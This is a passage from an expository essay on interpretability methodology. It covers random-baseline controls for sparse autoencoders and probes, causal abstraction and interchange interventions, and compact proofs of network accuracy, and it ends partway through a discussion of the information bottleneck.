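*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of activations, without training an autoencoder. None of 175 target features reached the threshold for discovery in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. A search without predefined targets, with 200 attempts on each random model, found only one feature across all three, an incoherent mixture of tokens. One possible reason these results differ from those with autoencoders is that an autoencoder has many adjustable weights of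 its own, which can fit regularities in the input.

As a further check, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests testing whether features recur when researchers train new autoencoders from different random starting points. Its autoencoders also earned high explanation scores on a randomly initialized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but their features did not recur. Features that recur are less likely to be accidents of one autoencoder's training.

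### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes which features are active, and a decoder, which contains their directions. In some versions, the researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more.

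The averaged or best scores for these baselines were close to those for full training: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, the goal is to change one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

These figures make the random baselines look stronger than they are. The near-matches in interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions aren't very random after training. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start. This is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so a direction can still learn a lot within the limit. Korznikov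 and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

The fully frozen versions did worse. On layer 12 of Gemma, one type of trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and scored 0.72 on editing. With a frozen decoder, it explained at most 57% and scored about 0.55. The editing score averages success in changing the target with success in preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. Freezing the decoder therefore removed most of the ability to edit. On layer 19, even the fully trained version scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods there.

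The match in predicting concepts is more damaging because an autoencoder with a frozen decoder achieved it. With 73,728 features to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with some of them. The editing test has a related weakness. It trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and good editing results may depend largely on that choice. A successful intervention can therefore also need a random baseline.

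Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment used artificial data with known features. They made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of the directions, and one of the others recovered three of the 3,200.

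Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the directions that generated the data. The experiment doesn't show what fraction of a language model's features autoencoders recover, because nobody knows the true features, and real features are unlikely to be independent of each other the way the experiment's were. The random baselines also don't show that trained networks lack structure, because a score that is equally high with and without learned structure is no evidence either way.

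### Networks trained on random labels

An untrained network is a limited control because it hasn't fitted anything. A stricter control is a network trained on the same inputs with random labels. If each input keeps the same random label throughout training, the network can match the labels only by memorising them.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* compared convolutional networks trained on random labels with ones trained on true labels. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and combine the results from many parallel channels. Both kinds of training produced nearly the same set of spatial filter patterns. These patterns reflect regularities in photographs, but by the test for a new basis, they are not evidence that a network has learned what distinguishes cats from dogs.

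The weights that combine channels behaved differently. The researchers compared them on a scale where 0 is the similarity to a randomly rotated copy and 1 is the similarity expected between two samples from the same distribution. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had highly similar encodings up to the fifth layer. Their similarity to networks trained on true labels was only about 0.2, so the encoding that memorising networks share is mostly not the one learned from true labels.

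This limits what we can conclude when several networks independently arrive at the same directions. Agreement makes an accident less likely, but networks can also converge on the same way to memorise. Even with random labels, the networks in the channel experiments had some structure to learn, because the training images included flipped and slightly shifted copies that had to be given the same label. Comparing true with random labels therefore separates structure that depends on the classes from structure that comes from the images and this copying procedure.

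### Control tasks for probes

Probes can memorise too. A probe that predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations may have found grammatical information there, or it may have identified the word and learned its usual label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a second probe of the same kind on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. Apart from the word's identity, nothing in the activations should match these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

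Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

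The control labels may be a poor match for the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, where memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. Its low selectivity made it look like the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested otherwise. The researchers question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone and not the activations.

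*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. As in a two-part code, both the probe's complexity and its errors add to the total.

A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when transplanted. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper's control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5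 7B on a score where 0.5 is chance.

The same idea could strengthen the evidence for belief-state geometry. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to points in a fractal. Researchers could assign those points to histories at random and refit the map. If the new fit were also good, it would mean the map was flexible enough to produce the fractal from almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that activations encode a property. Even if that is right, the network might not use the property.

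### Grokking without a neural network

Some signs may be genuine and still reveal little about neural networks in particular. A kernel machine has no layers or neurons. It compares a new input with every stored training example and adds up their contributions, giving more weight to similar ones. Ordinarily its measure of similarity is fixed, so it can't learn new features. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, added feature learning by repeating three steps:

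1. Fit the training data exactly.
2. Measure how strongly the machine's outputs respond to changes in each input direction, averaged over the training examples.
3. Rescale the inputs so that directions with a strong response count for more in the similarity measure.

On arithmetic modulo 61, accuracy on unseen cases stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. This is grokking, even though the training error was zero in every round and the method doesn't use gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. A harsh accuracy metric can't explain the jump, because the loss on unseen cases also barely changed before it. But during those early rounds, the matrix that rescales the inputs gradually became more regular.

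One block of that matrix links the first number to the second. By the end, the block's entries were nearly constant along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, much like the entries in the table of months, so Fourier waves are a natural basis for it too. For multiplication, the pattern appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, as in *The Discrete-Log Clock*. One-hidden-layer neural networks trained on the same tasks developed the same kind of matrix.

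Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable matrices of this form computes exactly the Fourier solution for modular arithmetic. The proof uses the complete table and a separate matrix for each answer, whereas the experiments used part of the table and one shared matrix. The proof therefore supports their explanation but does not show that the experimental machines worked the same way.

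They also supplied the symmetry by hand. They filled one row of a matrix with random numbers, shifted it by one place for each following row, and used the matrix to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel machine then generalised without learning any features, and did better than the machine that had to learn them. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table with the transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on unseen cases within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000. The cyclic symmetry was enough without any particular choice of frequencies.

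Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't rely on anything specific to neural networks, such as the size of their weights. This is right for a general explanation, but weight decay could still cause grokking in a particular transformer, since different learners can reach the same solution for different reasons. The kernel result doesn't undermine Nanda and colleagues' interventions, which tested what one network used. It strengthens the case that the Fourier basis comes from the task's symmetry and not from a special ability of neural networks.

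By Krakauer and colleagues' standard, a kernel machine could be emergent, because none of their five conditions requires neurons. But this one learns a new basis without compression. If it trains on half of the table modulo 61, it stores about 1,860 examples and a coefficient for each pairing of an example with one of the 61 answers, about 113,000 coefficients in all. The function it computes has a far shorter description, but the machine doesn't use it. Its learned features are not low-dimensional either. Four directions would be enough for a solution, a cosine and a sine for each input number, but the kernel machine and Mallinar and colleagues' neural networks both used more.

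### What each control can rule out

The controls are complementary, but a structure that passes all of them may still not affect the network's output. To test whether it does, researchers need to intervene on the structure and compare the effect with that of an equally flexible random edit.

| Control | False or weak positive it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the shape from word co-occurrence alone | A shape credited to the network's computation that simple word statistics already produce | Whether the network uses the inherited shape |
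| Apply the same tool to an untrained network, keeping the scale of the weights | Input structure that random layers preserve | Structure that training adds only to memorise |
| Freeze part of the autoencoder at random values | High scores that a large dictionary earns without learning its features | Whether the network has structure that the scores miss |
| Repeat the analysis from new random starting points | Features found by accident in one run | Encodings that memorising networks share |
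| Train on random labels | Structure that comes from the inputs or from fitting arbitrary targets | Whether the remaining structure forms a short rule |
| Give the probe a control task | Accuracy that comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise | Shortcuts that the control labels don't match |
| Shuffle labels within groups, such as positions | Accuracy that comes from detecting the group | Other shortcuts within each group |
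| Train a different kind of learner on the same task | Claims that a basis is specific to neural networks | How a particular network computes its answers |

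## When is a short description of a network faithful to it?

A circle, a curve or a board found in a network's activations is only part of an explanation of what the network does. The explanation also needs a procedure for reading these variables from the activations and a rule for calculating the output from them. Its length is separate from the compressed size of the weights. A short explanation can be wrong, so an effective theory has to be faithful as well as short. Researchers usually test faithfulness by comparing the effects of interventions.

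### Swapping values between inputs

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects are the same within each pair or different within each pair. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, and a diamond with a square matches a smiling face with a frowning one, but two diamonds don't match a smiling face with a frowning one.

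One algorithm checks whether the first pair is the same, checks whether the second pair is the same, and then compares the two results. A small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, can do this with whole numbers from 0 to 9 in place of objects. Its first layer has four units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The first two units are both 0 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise one of them is positive. Their sum, D₁, is the distance between the first two numbers, and the sum of the other two units, D₂, is the distance between the last two. Later layers compute

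|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99 (D₁ + D₂),

and the network answers "no match" if the result is positive and "match" if it is not.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the algorithm. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with the values they take on another input, and lets the run continue.

| Run | First two units | Last two units | Result | Answer |
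|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no match |
| 4, 6, 7, 7 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | no match |
| 5, 5, 2, 3 with the first two units from 4, 6, 7, 7 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | −1.97 | match |

Both original inputs give "no match", but the swap produces "match". The algorithm predicts this, because after the swap both pairs count as different. The prediction depends only on the fact that 4 and 6 differ, so "same or different" is a coarse variable that replaces the exact values of the two units. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, across many pairs of inputs, in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

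In a trained network, each variable is usually spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on this task found no separate groups of units for the two comparisons, but did find the comparisons after rotating a layer's activations. The method, distributed alignment search, uses a reversible map to convert the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between inputs, then converts the result back and continues the run. Researchers train the map to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, so the explanation includes a component trained to pass the test.

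### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that passing the test means very little if the map can be any reversible function. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map gives perfect agreement, provided that:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
2. different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
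3. from every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer;
4. the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
5. the network solves the task.

The researchers proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 if the weights are exact real numbers. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to the small networks they trained and found no two with the same activations.

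The proof uses the second assumption to identify each input from its activation vector. It then constructs a map that encodes the input's identity in every coordinate separately, which is possible because a single real number can distinguish countably many inputs. A lookup table can then convert any one coordinate into whatever value the algorithm's variable should have.

After a swap, some coordinates hold one input's serial number and the rest hold another's. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation vector. In the proof, this vector is chosen so that the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough such vectors, because uncountably many produce each answer and there are only countably many possible swaps.

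In the equality task, such a map would already contain the right answer to every swap, and the later layers would only have to output it. The network wouldn't need to compare the pairs, because the map would already include the comparison. This is memorisation again, with the lookup table in the explanation instead of the network.

### Good scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find one, using reversible neural networks as the maps. In the equality task, the most complex map reached over 80% agreement on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

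Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and it outputs the other name. Of four models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task, but the researchers found near-perfect maps between the algorithm and untrained versions of all four. The theorem does not cover these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

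Training did not find every map that the theorem guarantees. A third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% agreement with all the maps, including the complex ones. With 1,000 training swaps, a complex map reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on its training data. The map apparently could memorise a thousand answers but not a million. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but they overstate it when they write that reversible networks could not learn them. Reversible networks failed on the copying algorithm but learned maps for most of the others.

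### Restricting the map to linear functions

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' own experiments offer some support for this. They used a task with two equivalent formulas:

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R).

Here P, Q and R each state that the two objects in one pair are the same. An algorithm based on the left side has different internal variables from one based on the right. The researchers trained one network to hold the left side's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the right side's, so they knew the correct explanation of each. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly in that layer, and the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With complex maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

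Linear maps can therefore distinguish a true explanation from a false one, although a false one may still score well above chance. Geiger and colleagues also argue that we should expect linear encoding because later parts of a system can easily read information stored that way. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. The restriction to linear maps still allows for circles and curves, since a linear map can select the subspace that contains one.

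But some networks do store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks represent a symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's length. A researcher who allowed only linear maps might wrongly conclude that such a network had no variable for position. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear results more believable but can't formally justify that preference.

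A linear map can also be long. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each activation has 1,024 numbers, and the researchers swapped half of the new coordinates. Specifying which 512-dimensional subspace to swap takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers. They trained each map on a million swaps with two possible answers each, so the answers contained at most a million bits. At four bits per number, the map would take more bits than the answers. This may help explain why linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Those scores led Sutter and colleagues to suspect that the maps were partly learning the task.

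### Requiring the map to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limits on the map between network and algorithm, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm that solves the same task. They argue that this is harmless because implementing an algorithm is only a minimal condition for a good explanation, which must also predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares two relations. The same ability should then carry over to arrows that point up or down. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or too broad, even if it described the original answers well.

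A test of this kind separated trained from untrained networks. In Sutter and colleagues' first experiments with sentences, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, probably because they had learned facts about particular names. On the trained model, complex maps still agreed perfectly with the algorithm and linear maps did fairly well.

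The result depends on what kind of new cases researchers test. New sentences with old names did not expose the problem, and new names may not expose every similar problem. Geiger and colleagues point to a more ambitious test, in which researchers used linear maps to find the variables behind a model's comparison of numbers. Those variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the question changed in irrelevant ways, such as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

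Generalisation also doesn't show that the network carries out each step of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair is the same and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair is the same, but a researcher can infer this from the first comparison and the final answer. A reversible map can therefore make the circuit look like the three-step algorithm on every input. But to imitate a change in the first comparison alone, the researcher has to rewire the circuit so that its final step depends only on the second pair and the new value, which adds a calculation that the original circuit didn't perform.

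### Charging for the map

A third response is to count the complexity of the map as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older debate about probes, in which description length was one proposed remedy. Geiger and colleagues similarly favour compact explanations, because the principles that describe a task briefly may be the ones that an effective learner would use to solve it. Applied to causal abstraction, the total length would be

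bits for the algorithm + bits for the map + bits for the remaining errors.

This is a two-part code in which the algorithm and the map together form the model. Under this code, the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof has no advantage, because it is no shorter than a list of the outcomes. A rotation that takes a few thousand bits and predicts nearly all the outcomes of a million swaps would be much shorter than that list.

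The experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map needed to match a network to the algorithm becomes simpler as the network learns. For the untrained 410-million-parameter model, near-perfect agreement required a map with eight layers. Later in training, one or two layers were enough, and by the end a linear map came close to that level of agreement. If maps with fewer layers take fewer bits to describe, the description of the network in terms of this algorithm became shorter during training, but Sutter and colleagues did not measure the maps in bits.

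However, these totals are hard to compare when the data come from interchange interventions. In an ordinary two-part code, the data are the same whichever model someone proposes. Here the data are the network's answers after swaps, and the map determines what each swap does to the activations. Two researchers with different maps are therefore describing different experiments, and one total may be shorter only because that experiment's results are easier to describe. A fair comparison needs some fact about the network that doesn't change with the explanation.

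### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a network's accuracy over all possible inputs as that fixed fact. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

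The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works to avoid checking most inputs, and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. It guarantees a minimum accuracy that may be lower than the true one. The proof can therefore be judged by its length and by how close this minimum is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes an explanation of a network good, treats length as a test of the explanation's simplicity and closeness as a test of the explanation's accuracy.

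According to Gross and colleagues, the head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Attention depends on size so consistently that one direction in the matrix that controls attention is about 620 times as strong as the next.

The researchers turned this knowledge into 102 proof strategies. One uses the fact that attention averages contributions from the four positions, so a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on related inputs with four. A shorter strategy also groups all numbers well below the maximum, because they receive little attention, and assumes that the network handles every number in the group as badly as the worst one.

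| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

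The refinement in the third row uses knowledge of which quantities barely vary to double the guaranteed accuracy, with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. It could minimise f and g separately, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, which makes the result too pessimistic. If g hardly depends on z, the proof can instead average g over z for each y, add that average to f before minimising, and treat the small remainder separately. In another comparison, proofs that treated attention as depending on size alone tended to give tighter guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true.

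The length of a proof mainly measures running time, which isn't the same as the length of an explanation, because a very short rule can take a long time to check. The unexplained dimensions in the last column are closer to description length. They count the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour once the explanation's assumptions hold. Without an explanation, the network's behaviour takes one score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The shorter proofs leave about 2¹³, or 8,192, free numbers.

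But the dimensions given for the network add up to only about 8,300 weights. The explanation is far shorter than a table of the network's behaviour, yet it has only slightly fewer free parameters than the network. For example, Gross and colleagues could not find a shorter way to verify the copying step than multiplying out its matrices.

### Choosing between explanations

An important advantage of proofs over trained maps is that a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, built a program that takes a network and a proposed explanation and calculates a minimum for the network's accuracy. That minimum must be correct for any explanation, so a wrong one makes the guarantee weak or useless.

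Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the task is to predict the result of performing one rearrangement after another, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier studies of such networks had reached different explanations. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked and used it to build an idealised version of each network, in which an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. The correct answer therefore wins by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a single calculation gives that margin.

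The real network differs somewhat from the idealised one, so the program calculates how much the difference could change each score. It counts an input as correct only if the margin is large enough that this change could not make the answer wrong. This took a third of the time needed to run every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee in less time than checking every input would take. The comparison is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for the networks with strong guarantees. The evidence is much weaker for the other 55%, where the explanation may be incomplete or the method of bounding errors too pessimistic.

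The same approach exposed a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Researchers had identified the circles in these networks but had checked the step between the circles and the output by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this provides no compression, because the description of the step is a record of what it does on each pair.

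They studied a network trained on addition modulo 59 and found that each neuron's output wave was shifted by twice as much as its input wave. With w = 2πk/59 and φ for the input shift, the neurons for one frequency approximately add up to an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right side is the score that picks out the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle to the area under a curve, in the same way that students first learn to approximate an integral. ReLU is useful here because it keeps only half of the wave. Without it, the positive and negative parts would cancel and the integral would be zero.

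One formula thus replaces separate accounts of hundreds of neurons, leaving open only how evenly the neurons' shifts are spaced and how wide the rectangles are. Yip and colleagues used it to bound the error for all 3,481 inputs in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the inputs one by one. They set a modest standard, counting a bound as useful if it was smaller than the quantity being approximated. The same structure appeared in 150 other networks. The formula is stronger evidence than the circles because it explains a calculation for which previous explanations had only listed the results.

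### Small errors and worst cases

All these proofs concern networks with one main layer of computation. The greatest obstacle to extending them to larger networks may be the small errors that an explanation leaves. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the matrix that determines attention is a product of several smaller matrices. Each smaller matrix is close to a simple one, and so is the product. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the possibility that all the errors reinforce one another. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

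The errors mostly cancel, but the researchers had no short argument for why they must, and they suspect that often none exists. Deep networks would make the problem worse because errors can combine at every additional layer. Nonlinear steps add to the difficulty. Yip and colleagues note that a single matrix can replace a stack of ten purely linear layers, but all ten matrices may matter if each layer is followed by a ReLU.

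This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence against an effective theory. The equations of fluid flow don't hold in the worst case either. The molecules in a glass of water could all move upward at once, but engineers ignore this because it is overwhelmingly unlikely. Screening off also concerns probabilities, so an explanation could meet that standard even if no short proof ruled out an unlucky combination of errors. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens, which would be closer to how effective theories work in physics.

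### Splitting weights and activations into parts

Two other methods build description length into the search for an explanation. Braun and colleagues, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), divide a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Their training objective favours simple components and the use of as few as possible on any one input. If a network contains a thousand mechanisms but only five matter for a given input, an explanation of what the network does on that input needs to describe only those five. Because the components must add up to the original weights, there is no separate map in which a researcher could hide a calculation.

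The method recovered the known mechanisms of several small artificial networks, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that is less sensitive to its settings and works on slightly larger networks. Such networks are useful tests because their mechanisms are known, but the results don't show how short a description of a language model would be.

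*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the same principle to sparse autoencoders. The usual training goal favours ever larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, a dictionary could contain one feature for each training example. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but the dictionary would be a memorised list. Counting bits discourages this, because a larger dictionary takes more bits to describe, as does the choice of each active feature.

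In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features resembling pen strokes. Whole memorised digits made the dictionary too long, and tiny fragments required too many features per image. This result fits the intuition that strokes are the natural parts of a digit, but a short description of the activations doesn't establish what the network does with them.

### Very large causal graphs

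The strongest reason to doubt that language models have short descriptions comes from attempts to trace their computations. Krakauer and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that even simple responses seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph, with a node for each active feature and a link for each influence of one feature on another. If no much smaller description is faithful, the model may have no effective theory for those responses.

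However, the size of a graph depends on the choice of nodes. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which a better choice made the explanation much simpler. They first traced line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. If all names are equally long, naming one feature takes about 23 bits, so naming the two that are typically active for a character count takes about 47, before stating how active they are. The count can instead be described as a position along a curve, and naming one of 150 positions takes about 7 bits. The curve itself has to be described too, but one description covers every prompt. Using curves also replaces many separate links between features with a single rotation that aligns one curve with another.

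A graph of one response is also closer to a record of a single run than to a general rule. A record of every step a calculator takes to add two long numbers would be large, even though the procedure for addition is short. We would therefore expect large graphs both from a complicated model with no short description and from a model that applies a short procedure many times.

The simplification took considerable work and may not be possible everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes and swaps alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. They found the right variables through the features. They could then describe the geometry because they could easily count the characters in a line and label every example. They expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to measure, and suggest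 these may need descriptions with several levels or patterns in the weights of the whole model.

A complete description of a language model is likely to be long, even if many of its parts can be described briefly. No rule gives a country's capital from its name, so a model that knows the capitals has to store them one by one, and a complete description has to list them. Other abilities may consist of many partial rules, as the Othello network's method of updating the board seems to.

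Nobody has shown that a particular ability of a language model lacks a short faithful description. This would be hard to show because Kolmogorov complexity can be bounded only from above, so a failed search shows only that one set of variables and one method didn't work. The evidence supports short descriptions for a few narrow tasks, mostly in small networks, and even for these the remaining errors are often too large for a tight guarantee.

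## Can information measures detect coarse-graining inside a network?

Researchers might be able to use information measures to detect coarse-graining without first proposing an explanation of the network, because they can calculate these measures from recorded activations alone. If a layer has replaced a detailed description of its input with a coarser one, it should carry less information about that input, and a suitable measure should detect the loss.

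The basic quantity is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, so H(X) is 3 bits. If T records only whether X is odd or even, I(X; T) is 1 bit, but if T is 1,000 − X, I(X; T) is the full 3 bits.

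In the second case T looks nothing like X, but each value of T still identifies one value of X. Mutual information depends only on which values a variable distinguishes, so reversible changes of coordinates don't affect it. This invariance makes it attractive for comparing layers, but also causes most of the problems in applying it to networks.

### Do layers forget their inputs?

Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It treats a good representation T as one that keeps the information in X about the answer Y and discards the rest. Formally, it minimises

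I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities while training small fully connected networks. Each input assigned binary digits to twelve points on a sphere, and the rule for the answer did not depend on how the sphere was rotated. Grouping the 4,096 possible patterns by rotation gives 64 groups, so an ideal layer would need to keep at most 6 bits of information about the 12-bit input. The networks used tanh, a nonlinear function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

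Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the answer in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They attributed this loss of information to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced this result and then replaced tanh with ReLU. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a random input by a weight. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so all products above about 1.7 land in the top bin and all products below about −1.7 land in the bottom one. Weights tend to grow during training. If the input has a standard deviation of 1 and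 the weight reaches 10, about 87% of inputs fall into those two bins, and the measured information drops towards 1 bit. ReLU is flat only for negative numbers, so a growing weight keeps spreading the positive half of the inputs over more bins.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether noise from random batches causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Networks trained on all the examples at once compressed about as much as those trained on random batches, so batch noise was not the main cause. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others did the reverse.

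### Why one-to-one networks lose nothing

The bins were part of the measurement, not the network. Activations of 0.9951 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin, but the next layer receives the exact values and can respond to the difference. If every input produces a different activation vector, T determines X, so H(X | T) is zero and I(X; T) equals H(X), whatever the network has learned.

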